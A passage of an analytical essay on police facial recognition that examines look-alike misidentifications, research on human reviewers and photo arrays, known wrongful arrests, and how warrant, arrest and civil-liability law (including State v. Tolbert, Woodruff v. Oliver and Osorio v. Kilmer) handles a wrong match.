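A witness who picks the defendant again in court adds very little. Drew (2026), in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, cites an analysis of 250 people cleared by DNA evidence after conviction, 161 of whom an eyewitness had confidently misidentified in court. When a facial recognition match is wrong, the photo array shows the witness an innocent person's face, and seeing that face can change what she remembers. Drew also describes some psychologists who think eyewitness memory deserves more trust than it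 now gets. They may well be right about uncontaminated memories, but a witness with a good memory can still mistake one man for another who looks very like him.

### Whether a better photo array would help

Police usually fill an array with people who look like the suspect, so that he does not stand out. Oriet and Fitzgerald (2017), in *The single lineup paradigm*, found that this does little to protect an innocent suspect from the look-alike problem.

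In the first experiment, 390 people watched a three-second video of one of two men, both clean-shaven, white, brown-haired and about 25. Everyone then saw a six-photo array in which the first man was the suspect, so he was guilty for participants who had watched him and innocent for those who had watched the second man. The researchers varied how closely the other five photographs resembled the suspect. Across three experiments, closer resemblance led fewer people to identify the suspect when he was guilty but barely reduced identifications when he was innocent.

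The likely reason is that people chosen for resembling an innocent suspect usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does, because the features they share with the suspect are not necessarily the ones the suspect shares with the culprit. When Oriet and Fitzgerald chose people who looked like the culprit, closer resemblance did protect innocent suspects, though it also reduced correct identifications.

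In most investigations police don't know what the culprit looks like, so they can't choose the other five people in a photo array for their resemblance to the culprit. After a face search they could, using the probe image. The candidate list is a poor source for these five because the culprit may be one of the candidates, and an array should contain only one possible culprit. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) suggests adding known-innocent faces to candidate lists, such as look-alikes who had died before the crime. Police could fill a photo array with similar people. If witnesses often picked one of them, police would learn that an identification in that case was weak evidence.

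Fitzgerald reports that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, in draft guidance that was open for comment until May 2026, tells police not to corroborate a match solely with an eyewitness identification. Detroit's police department adopted a similar rule in 2023, barring arrests based only on a face match and an eyewitness identification.

### People who choose from candidate lists

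Police often describe the analyst's review of the candidate list as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested how well people check the software's matches. They ran Australian passport photographs through commercial software that searched more than a million others, and showed participants the eight most similar faces. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the person in the original passport photograph. Participants had to find that person or say that nobody matched.

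With adult faces and no time limit, 36 students were right 45 per cent of the time. A second experiment included children's faces and gave participants 18 seconds for each list. In that experiment, 24 passport officers who used the software at work were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as 48 untrained people. Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have been right in half the trials, more often than either group. Seven specialist examiners were right 69 per cent of the time. They missed the right person about as often as the others, but picked a wrong one less often.

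These results also come closest to directly measuring the look-alike problem. The participants were looking at good photographs and did not have to remember anyone. Many of their mistakes with the right person present were probably due to ageing, since the two pictures of an adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing can't explain the mistakes they made when the right person was absent. White and colleagues suggest that software searching an enormous database finds wrong faces that are easier to confuse with the target than those researchers had picked for earlier experiments.

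Participants also did slightly better with non-white faces (52 per cent) than with white ones (48 per cent). Most earlier research suggests that white participants, at least, would do worse with non-white faces. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes among them. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test this explanation and offer it only as a possibility.

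Experience may help, but the evidence is mixed. White and colleagues found no relationship between passport officers' accuracy and their years of service. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study of 99 professional reviewers in which those who did up to ten comparisons a day made mistakes 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who did more than fifty. Frequent practice might have improved the second group, or people who are good at the work may end up doing more of it. Few police departments test their analysts, so they may do better or worse than any of these groups.

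Passport photographs are also far better than most security camera stills. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots, with one picture in each pair reduced to low resolution. The researchers used software to select hard pairs, including pairs of different men with high similarity scores.

| Pixels between the eyes | People's accuracy | People's certainty | Software's accuracy |
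|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |

Accuracy could fall below 50 per cent partly because participants could answer "unsure", which did not count as correct. Their certainty hardly changed as their accuracy fell sharply, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a match from a blurred image is right. Reviewers are supposed to check the software's work, but the software, which used a fixed cut-off, was far more accurate than the participants until only five pixels separated the eyes.

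Training does not remove the problem. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment in which forensic experts judged 94 to 99 per cent of pairs correctly with the best surveillance images but only 45 to 54 per cent with the worst.

### Whether the software's ranking sways the reviewer

A reviewer may see more of a likeness in a face if she knows that the software ranked it highly. Stewart and Kukucka tested this with 149 American adults recruited online. Each person saw a surveillance picture of a real robbery suspect beside three candidates whom the software had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found these similar-looking people online, presumed they were innocent, and randomly assigned them confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

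People rated whichever face had a score of 98 as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the face scored 90 and 3.2 for the face scored 84. But the scores did not affect which candidate they finally chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate.

In a second task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as being in prison at the time of the robbery, and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Among the 84 people who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with the convictions, 26 per cent the prisoner and 23 per cent the Coast Guard veteran. Analysts who can see each candidate's arrest history could be misled in the same way.

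The most worrying result, which has little to do with bias, is that most participants picked someone when no candidate was the robber. In the first task 74 per cent did so, and in the second 57 per cent, although they could answer "none of them". Many may not have been paying close attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes in a six-item check at the end. They were also untrained, and professional examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. However, the faces in the experiment were not especially similar, and a search of millions of photographs would probably find more similar ones.

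Most evidence about trained examiners comes from fingerprint comparison. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a computer search before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. This effect was stronger than that of the random face scores, and it occurred in professionals. Face analysts are probably susceptible too.

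A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision can guard against this kind of influence. But she can't check the match independently, because she is still judging how much the suspect looks like the person in the same picture. Neither could the detective in *People v. Reyes*, for the same reason.

### How corroboration failed in known wrongful arrests

The security guard who picked Robert Williams from a photo array in Detroit had not seen the theft. She could only compare his photo with the video of it, as the software and the analyst had already done, so her identification was not an independent check on the match.

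In other cases the witness had seen the culprit and still picked the wrong person, as the victim did in Porcha Woodruff's case. Fitzgerald similarly describes how a search wrongly matched Beau Burgess, whose case became public in February 2026, to the probe image, and an eyewitness then picked him from an array. These arrests fit the look-alike argument, although a few cases can't show how often such misidentifications happen.

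Police in Fargo, North Dakota, identified Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, as a bank thief. Officers arrested her in July 2025, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. She spent nearly six months in jail before records cleared her. Those records were strong independent evidence, and police could have looked for them before arresting her.

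Lipps sued in September 2026, seeking $10 million. Her lawyers allege that police treated the match as probable cause and had no other evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

After two men beat a security guard in Pagedale, Missouri, near St. Louis, a transit police detective ran a poor-quality security image through a face search, which returned Christopher Gatlin's mugshot. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* quotes the Washington Post's description of him as a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties to the scene and no history of violence. The lack of ties and of a violent history should have prompted detectives to look for something connecting him to the attack, though neither proves innocence. He could not pay the $75,000 bond, spent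 about 16 months in jail, and took more than two years to clear his name. He has since sued, alleging that nobody double-checked the match, according to CaraComp's *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026).

Jacksonville, Florida, where officers arrested Willie Lynch, has also had wrongful arrests. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes them to police treating candidates as probable cause instead of investigating them independently. In Maryland, according to the AI Incident Database, the evidence that cleared Alonzo Sawyer of an assault in 2022 came from his wife, who knew him and had good reason to look for it.

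The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined such failures using police records from across the country. The newspaper's summary for the Online Journalism Awards reports that at least 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these departments were breaking their own rules. Officers often treated the match as confirmed after comparing the faces themselves or showing a witness an array. Fortune (2025) adds that police in most of these cases did not collect basic information such as alibis, and that some ignored contradictory evidence, including DNA.

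The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests at the time. The ACLU of Georgia and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* later referred to more than a dozen, and CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Software* (2026) put the number at 14 in September 2026. The totals depend on which arrests are included, since police may run a face search and also have other reasons, good or bad, to suspect the person.

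### What the number of wrongful arrests can show

Police object that a dozen or so mistakes are too few to judge a technique they use so often. Nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow, so nobody can tell whether fourteen wrongful arrests is a high rate or a low one. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches, but that figure excludes searches by local police, who were involved in most of the known wrongful arrests.

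Police also describe many matches that phone records, DNA or the suspect's admissions later confirmed. Fitzgerald begins his talk with one success, the conviction of Andres Rafael Viola for child sexual abuse offences, in which facial recognition helped. *Man vs. Machine*, a law review article, describes the software as a cornerstone of the investigations into the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It also quotes Chuck Wexler, who directs a police research organisation, as saying that the rioters would have been "100 times harder to identify" twenty years earlier. Wexler was referring to digital traces in general, but investigators often started following those traces with a face search.

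These successes show that a match can be very useful when police investigate it further. But neither they nor the known wrongful arrests give an error rate, because police have more reason to publicise cases that went well, and the count of wrongful arrests leaves out undiscovered mistakes. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports the Post's warning that its eight cases "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments need not disclose their use of the software.

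Prosecutors eventually dropped all eight of those cases, according to The Washington Post, but each suspect had to fight to clear his or her name. An innocent person who was convicted, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, would probably not be on the list. That weakens any argument by supporters of the lead view that the system worked, if slowly, because nobody was convicted. Garvie reports that Nijeer Parks considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence. If he had, his case might have been recorded as another correct match confirmed by an admission.

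NIST has tested many of these programs, so the Post was wrong to say that they have had "zero scientific testing". But nobody has adequately tested the whole process, in which an analyst picks a candidate from a poor still, a detective agrees, and a witness sees an array. Even a reliable accuracy figure for the whole process would be an average over very different cases, so it would be of little use in judging either a case where the defendant's phone and DNA were at the scene or one where a single stranger picked the defendant from an array.

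### Evidence that a resemblance cannot produce

The table applies the test of independence to the evidence that most often follows a match, on the assumption that the match is wrong and the suspect looks like the culprit.

| Later evidence | Could his looks produce it? | Other ways it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger picks him from an array | Yes | Suggestive procedure, or a memory that has changed |
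| A detective, analyst or juror compares him with the probe image | Yes | Knowing that the software chose him |
| A relative or close friend recognises him in the video | Sometimes, if the image is poor | Police telling them whom to expect |
| A tattoo, scar or gait in the video matches his | Rarely | Features that many people share |
| Phone or bank records place him at the scene | No | Records too vague about time or place |
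| His DNA or fingerprints are at the scene | No | An innocent visit, or an examiner's mistake |
| Police find the stolen goods in his home | No | Someone else left or sold them there |
| He confesses or pleads guilty | No | Pressure, or details that police supplied |

The evidence in the "No" entries varies in strength. Phone records are strong evidence if they show the suspect was at a small shop at the minute of the robbery. They add almost nothing if they only show he was in the same city, particularly when police searched a database of local arrest photographs, since most people in it probably live nearby.

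Forensic evidence can also lose some of its independence if the examiner knows about the match. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, DNA analysts read the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. The effect is larger when the evidence is ambiguous. It is likely to be small for a clear DNA profile from a single person, but an examiner comparing a partial fingerprint should not know that facial recognition has already matched the suspect.

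A confession is strongest as evidence when it includes a detail that only the culprit would know and that police did not mention first, such as where he threw the gun. A bare guilty plea, like Francisco Arteaga's, includes no such detail.

Police also have to look for evidence that could count against the match. If they check only whether the suspect had ever visited the area, they will often find that he had, and they may treat a coincidence as confirmation. Better tests are those that could clear him, such as checking his alibi, comparing his height with that of the man in the video, or checking his bank records for the time of the crime.

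By these standards, the tattoos in *Reyes* and the sister's recognition of Tybear Miles were good checks on the match, but the photo array in *Shah* was a poor one.

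## Whether warrant, arrest and civil liability law catches a bad match

Supporters of the lead view can point to checks on police outside the trial. Police need probable cause to arrest, judges approve warrants, and an officer who breaks the rules may lose the evidence or face a lawsuit. Recent cases suggest that these checks can catch an officer who conceals a match or has no other evidence, but they do much less when the officer is honest and the match is wrong.

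### The warrant in *State v. Tolbert*

On 14 February 2024, a man on East 152nd Street in Cleveland let another man walk past him, followed him, and shot him twice in the back. City cameras recorded the killing, but detectives did not know the gunman's name. The gunman ran off, came back a few minutes later in different trousers to look for something on the ground, and then ran towards 403 East 152nd Street, a three-storey building with several flats.

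*State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an Ohio appeals court opinion, describes how police got a name six days later. A detective watching a live camera saw a man with the same build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and go to a shop. Detectives sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares intelligence between police agencies. The centre ran them through Clearview AI, whose database holds more than 70 billion images taken from the internet. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the search returned at least eight photographs of several people. In an email that reached Detective Michael Legg, the centre called one of these people, Qeyeon Tolbert, a "likely match".

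Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. He wrote in his affidavit that police, through the centre, had "received an identification" of the man and learned that he was on parole at 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1. He did not mention facial recognition, Clearview or the other candidates. He also left out the disclaimer on the search results, which described the results as leads that officers must verify independently and barred their use as admissible evidence in court or in "any court filing". A judge signed the warrant. Officers searched the apartment the next day, found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and arrested Tolbert. A grand jury charged him with aggravated murder.

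Tolbert asked the trial court to suppress the evidence and to hold a *Daubert* hearing on the software. Prosecutors said they would not offer the match at trial, so the court held no *Daubert* hearing. The hearing in January 2025 was about whether Legg had misled the judge who signed the warrant, and nobody had to show how often Clearview's program is right about a still from a shop camera.

The trial judge suppressed everything from the apartment, including the pistol. He said Legg would have raised "a red flag" by disclosing that his source was "admittedly unreliable", and he called the reference to parole "a little poison". But he made no findings on the questions the law required him to answer, and the appeals court reversed him for that reason in September 2025. Calabrese did not decide whether the affidavit was misleading. The trial court then suppressed the evidence again, and the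 State brought a second appeal, which was still undecided in June 2026, when Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported on the groups supporting Tolbert.

### Whether Legg misled the judge

Tolbert's first argument relies on *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). At a *Franks* hearing, the defendant must show that the officer probably included a false statement in the affidavit, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false statement and, if the rest of the affidavit doesn't establish probable cause, suppresses whatever police found. In Ohio, an officer is reckless if he seriously doubted what he wrote. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about whether he would.

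Legg's use of the word "identification" is the best evidence against him. The centre had offered him a likely match based on similar features, and he had the results showing other people. The ACLU compares this to *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case in which an officer wrote that a witness "recognized" a suspect, although the witness had said only that the man looked a lot like the attacker. The court found that affidavit misleading.

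The State can reply that Legg believed he had the right man. He had compared the stills with other pictures of Tolbert, and police had watched the suspect go in and out of the building. If he was sure, it is hard to say he had serious doubts. But his statement to the judge was about what the centre had reported, and he could have been sure of Tolbert's guilt while knowing that he was overstating the report.

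Clearview's disclaimer probably matters less. The company can't decide what a judge may consider, and judges have long issued warrants on hearsay and other information that a jury could not hear. On remand, the trial court treated the warrant application as a court filing that needs admissible evidence. The State disputes this and is probably right. The ACLU argues that the affidavit was misleading either way. Even without the disclaimer, the judge needed to know that the "identification" came from a face search that returned several candidates.

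Tolbert's second argument relies on *State v. Castagnola* (2015), an Ohio Supreme Court case about officers who present their own conclusions as facts. The suspect said on a recording that he had looked up someone's address in court records. A detective assumed he had done this online and stated it as fact in an affidavit, and a judge let police search the suspect's computer. The court ruled that the evidence from the computer was inadmissible. An officer may draw reasonable inferences, but must disclose the facts behind any significant one so that the judge can test it. An inference is more likely to be significant if it is directly relevant to probable cause and if the reasoning behind it is complex.

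Legg's inference seems significant on both counts. It gave the judge a name and an apartment number, and it depended on the software ranking faces, someone at the centre choosing one, and Legg deciding that the choice was right. An experienced detective can't treat that as routine interpretation, like explaining a slang word for a drug.

### Whether the surveillance was enough

Without the sentence about the identification, the affidavit still had good evidence linking the gunman to the building. He ran towards it after the shooting, and six days later a man who looked and walked like him used its front entrance. But Ohio courts generally won't uphold a warrant for a whole block of flats when police have grounds to search only one. Nothing else in Legg's account of the investigation connected the gunman with Apartment 1.

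The State argues that the surveillance was enough because the front door opens directly into Apartment 1 and nowhere else. Police recorded that the door opens into the apartment, but in a report dated the day after the warrant. The ACLU is right that the judge could not have relied on a fact that Legg left out of the affidavit, though including it might have saved the warrant.

The result may therefore depend on how the court classifies the sentence about the identification.

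| The court's finding | What it does next | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly or recklessly false | Removes the sentence and tests the rest | Close, but the rest does not clearly point to Apartment 1 |
| Misleading because of what Legg left out | Asks whether the missing facts would have defeated probable cause | The State probably wins |
| A significant hidden inference, made intentionally or with conscious indifference | Suppresses the evidence without testing the rest | Tolbert wins |
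| A significant hidden inference, made negligently | Replaces the inference with the facts behind it and tests the affidavit again | The State probably wins |

The State does well in the second and fourth rows because a candid affidavit would have been quite strong. Legg could have written that a face search returned several people, that the centre considered one of them a likely match, and that this man was on parole in the building the gunman had run towards. Looking like the gunman doesn't make a man more likely to live in that building, so a wrong match would rarely live there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 adults live in the building and that a wrong match could be any of 250,000 adults in Cleveland. A wrong match would live there about once in 12,500 searches. Even if someone had checked the addresses of eight candidates, one would live there by chance only about once in 1,600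 searches.

Those odds are too extreme, because neighbours may resemble each other more than random residents of a city do. Tolbert also argued that the state's records did not list the apartment as his parole address, and the calculation is worthless if he is right. If he is wrong, the address was good independent evidence, and the ACLU goes too far in saying the affidavit contained none.

Tolbert could make these arguments only because prosecutors eventually told him about the search. The ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* describes how Maryland police concealed their reliance on a false match when applying for a warrant to arrest Kimberlee Williams, who then spent six months in jail.

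### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, was investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. A face search led him to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Police arrested Osorio in Nebraska, and a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. As ID Tech reported, he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police department's own policy is to treat a match only as a lead.

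The phrase "conclusion by AI" overstates what the software does. A face search reports that two faces look alike, and a person concludes that the matched man committed the crime. But the ruling is sensible if Kilmer had only the resemblance, since detectives rarely know whether the culprit is in the database.

A police lawyer could respond by citing *Florida v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that a well-tested drug dog's alert can supply probable cause without other evidence. By the same reasoning, a match from a leading program on a clear photograph might one day be enough for probable cause if police could show how often such matches are right. The ACLU points out in *Tolbert* that a former Detroit police chief guessed the technology would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time if officers used it alone. His offhand estimate is far from the controlled testing that persuaded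 the Court in *Harris*.

Osorio hasn't won yet. At this stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, may later produce other evidence he relied on.

The indictment could also help Kilmer. In federal courts in the Sixth Circuit (Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee), an indictment normally establishes probable cause in a later lawsuit, although grand jurors usually hear only the prosecutor's side. The Sixth Circuit made an exception in *King v. Harwood* (2017) for cases in which an officer helped start the prosecution with knowing or reckless falsehoods. Osorio will probably need that exception, and the judge's remark about the "full picture" suggests how he might qualify for it.

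### *Woodruff v. Oliver*

In Detroit, Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit over an arrest that also began with a face search (*Woodruff v. Oliver*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025). The main difference was that a victim had picked out her photograph before police applied for the warrant.

A man told police that he had spent hours with a woman he didn't know, and that someone she had met then stole his car at gunpoint. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver asked colleagues to run a face search on a still from the station's video, in which a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, and an investigator narrowed them to Woodruff. One colleague reviewed the choice and another confirmed it. The court record contained no evidence of how the investigator chose her.

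Another detective put Woodruff's photograph into an array, and the victim chose it. The judge calls it an eight-year-old mugshot, although Argueta and colleagues call it a driving licence photograph. Police also had a lead that did not depend on the woman's looks. The man they caught in the stolen car had recognised her from a picture as "Trinidad", a Facebook friend. Nothing in the opinion suggests that anyone checked whether Woodruff was on his list of friends.

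A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate, none of whom had met Woodruff, then approved Oliver's request for a warrant. When Oliver saw Woodruff after the arrest, she knew immediately that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver's superiors would not let her disregard the warrant, and she could not reach the prosecutor that day. At the first hearing she told the magistrate, who said that only the prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the case. Woodruff was having contractions and went to hospital after her release that evening, and the charges against her lasted another 19 days.

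Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for Oliver. An officer who arrests someone under a valid warrant generally has a complete defence to a false arrest claim. Woodruff could overcome it only by showing that Oliver knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something material, which is essentially the *Franks* test applied in a civil suit.

Woodruff pointed out that Oliver's affidavit did not mention the age of the photograph, the pregnancy or a tattoo. Oliver had not prepared the array, and she did not know about the pregnancy. The tattoo was a better argument, because Oliver had reviewed a criminal record listing one on Woodruff's upper right arm before she drafted the affidavit, and she had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy thought that omitting the tattoo might have been negligent, but not reckless. She also found the omission immaterial,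 because the tattoo, which the record did not describe, might have been small, faded or out of view.

That is a fair reading of a two-word note in a police record. But the note was one of the few pieces of information Oliver had that could have distinguished Woodruff from a woman who looked like her. The tattoo was a large rose, as Oliver would have learned if she had visited Woodruff.

Woodruff argued that Oliver should have made such a visit. Levy answered that a court reviewing a warrant looks only at "the four corners of the affidavit", and that Oliver had no duty to keep investigating when she knew of no evidence that Woodruff was innocent. This rule gives officers an incentive not to check alibis, because an officer who never checks one has no results to leave out of the affidavit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), in a Florida case, alleges that a detective left out licence-plate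 data showing that the suspect's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. If the detective had never looked up the plates, the suspect could not have accused him of hiding the results.

Some courts may expect more investigation before an arrest. In *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), the Eighth Circuit denied immunity to an officer who had ignored plainly exculpatory evidence. It wrote that probable cause does not exist when "a minimal further investigation" would have cleared the suspect. Levy distinguished *Kuehl* because Oliver had not ignored any evidence she knew of. The Eighth Circuit covers North Dakota and Missouri, so the decision may help Angela Lipps and Christopher Gatlin, whose wrongful arrests began with face searches by police in those states.

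### When a photo array supplies probable cause

Judge Levy did not decide in *Woodruff* whether a photo array can make up for a bad match. The ACLU (2024) had urged her to, arguing in its own brief that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Levy called the ACLU's arguments about the technology compelling, but Woodruff, through her lawyer, declined to adopt them. American judges usually decide only the arguments that the parties make, so the question remains open.

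Police can usually rely on an eyewitness identification for probable cause. In *Ahlers v. Schebil* (1999), the Sixth Circuit held that an identification is enough unless the officer has an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. A defendant could argue that the facial recognition search gave the officer such a reason, but no court has to accept that argument.

Probable cause is also a low enough standard that a court could accept the array even after accounting for the resemblance. Courts don't require guilt to be more likely than not before an arrest. In the earlier example where only one lead in five was right, a suspect whom one witness picked was about 37 per cent likely to be guilty. On those figures, police could lawfully arrest three such suspects and expect about two of them to be innocent.

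### Qualified immunity and the Reno lawsuit

A person who is unlawfully arrested may still get no compensation. Qualified immunity protects an officer from damages unless she violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. Levy wrote in a footnote that Oliver would probably have been immune even if her reliance on facial recognition had left the warrant without probable cause, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her.

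Meredith, by contrast, denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. The two judges probably considered the right at different levels of detail. Many old cases hold that police may not arrest someone without probable cause or get a warrant by misleading a judge, but Levy had almost nothing to cite on whether an officer may rely on an array built around a face match.

*Osorio* may narrow that gap. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal circuit, where judges can consider decisions by trial courts within the circuit when deciding what officers should have known. But a single trial court ruling carries limited weight, and this one would give officers notice about arresting on a match alone, which is not what Oliver did.

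A casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. A police officer arrested Killinger without a warrant in 2023, even though he had identification in his own name that the officer could check on the spot. The match came from private security staff, so a police rule about running searches might not have covered it.

Whether the Reno police department is liable for a facial recognition arrest depends on its training, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). Cities have no qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically responsible when an employee violates someone's rights. The victim has to trace the violation to the city's policy or customs, or show that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. A written rule that a match is only a lead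 can therefore help protect a city whose officer ignored it. Breaking the rule doesn't by itself make an arrest unconstitutional, so the rule may give the person arrested little protection.

*Facing State-Created Danger in Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) proposes another basis for suing officials, a doctrine that makes them liable for dangers they create. Courts have mostly applied it when officials exposed someone to violence by a third person, and they may prefer to treat a wrongful arrest under the ordinary law of arrest. A claim under this doctrine would also face the same immunity defence.

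Lawsuits can still change police practice. Detroit settled Robert Williams's case in 2024, more than four years after officers arrested him outside his home. The city paid $300,000 and agreed to restrict arrests based on face searches.

### What happens to the criminal case

If a criminal court finds that police arrested a defendant unlawfully, it can suppress evidence the arrest produced, such as a confession or a gun in his pocket, but it will not normally dismiss the charges. In *United States v. Crews* (1980), police illegally detained a man and photographed him, and a robbery victim then identified him from the photograph. The Supreme Court held that she could identify him again at trial because her memory of the robber came from the robbery, not from the illegal arrest.

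After a face search, the defendant is often in a worse position because police usually show the witness an old photograph before they arrest anyone. The photo array is then not a product of the arrest, so a ruling that the arrest was unlawful doesn't exclude the identification. The defendant would have to challenge the array separately.

The exclusionary rule also has a broad exception for honest mistakes. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can generally use evidence that officers found while reasonably relying on a warrant, even if a court later finds there was no probable cause. The exception doesn't cover an officer who knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, so Legg's state of mind matters in *Tolbert*. If an officer fully disclosed a face search and sincerely overestimated its accuracy, prosecutors would have a much better chance of keeping the evidence.

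The exclusionary rule does little for an innocent person. When police search the home of someone they have wrongly matched, they probably won't find incriminating evidence for a court to suppress. The rule helps that person only indirectly, if the risk of losing evidence in other cases makes officers more careful.

A prosecution can continue after a judge excludes the match, as it did in the Minnesota case *Archambault*. During the unrest after George Floyd's murder in 2020, a camera recorded a man carrying a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul. An analyst ran a still through a face search, reviewed 20 booking photographs, and picked Gerald Archambault. She didn't keep the results. Four years after prosecutors charged Archambault with burglary, the judge barred the match from trial as unreliable but refused to dismiss the charge, because an independent tip had also identified him and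 was enough for probable cause. That result is sensible if the tipster had no connection with the search.

Prosecutors can act much faster than judges. Reason's *Miami Police Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition in Arrest of Homeless Man* describes a man whom police identified with a face search after he refused to give his name. Prosecutors quickly dropped the case because the officer lacked probable cause for the arrest. The case doesn't show that prosecutors catch bad matches, though, because the software may well have named the right man.

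### Whether police need a warrant to run the search

All these checks apply after police have a name. If a face search counted as a search under the Fourth Amendment, police would generally need a warrant before running it. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether it does. Luckett (2025) discusses how the Supreme Court's decisions on new technology might apply, and Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes regulating face searches through a special warrant.

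Under existing law, the defence would struggle to argue that police need a warrant to run a face recognition search on a single still. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world". The defence would rely on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court required a warrant for records of a phone's movements over a week or more. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that a federal judge applied the Fourth Amendment to a network of licence-plate cameras, calling it "indiscriminate mass surveillance". Both cases concern technology that can reveal where people have been, whereas a search on one picture of a burglar reveals a name. Using face recognition to follow someone across a city's cameras for weeks would be much closer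 to *Carpenter*.

A person whom the software wrongly matched would have a further problem, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and the face in the probe image belongs to someone else. He would have to argue that police violated his own rights by comparing that face with his database photograph, which may be a mugshot the government already holds.

Requiring a warrant for a facial recognition search could protect privacy, but it would rarely stop a mistaken match. The Cleveland detectives had video of a man shooting someone, and almost any judge would have let them try to identify him. To prevent wrongful arrests, the judge would also have to set conditions, such as requiring a minimum image quality or independent evidence before police could act on the result.

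## Whether defendants find out that a search was run

Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue over a facial recognition search because he found out about it. Many people arrested after a search never learn of it, so they cannot use a right to challenge it. Nobody has counted them nationally, but police records and defence lawyers' accounts both suggest that defendants have often not been told.

### What police wrote in their reports

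The best evidence comes from The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024). Reporters spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using the software to identify suspects. Departments in 15 states supplied records of more than 1,000 investigations over four years. Thirty departments also supplied arrest warrants and incident reports, which the reporters compared with public court files. The reporters then contacted as many of the defendants or their lawyers as they could, and the vast majority did not know that police had used facial recognition.

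Officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Pflugerville, Texas, officers said they had learned a shoplifter's name "by utilization of investigative databases", which is true but too vague to reveal that a facial recognition search was run. In Evansville, Indiana, officers said they had recognised an attacker from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photographs. They may have compared the tattoos, which would be good independent evidence, but they left out the search that had helped them identify him.

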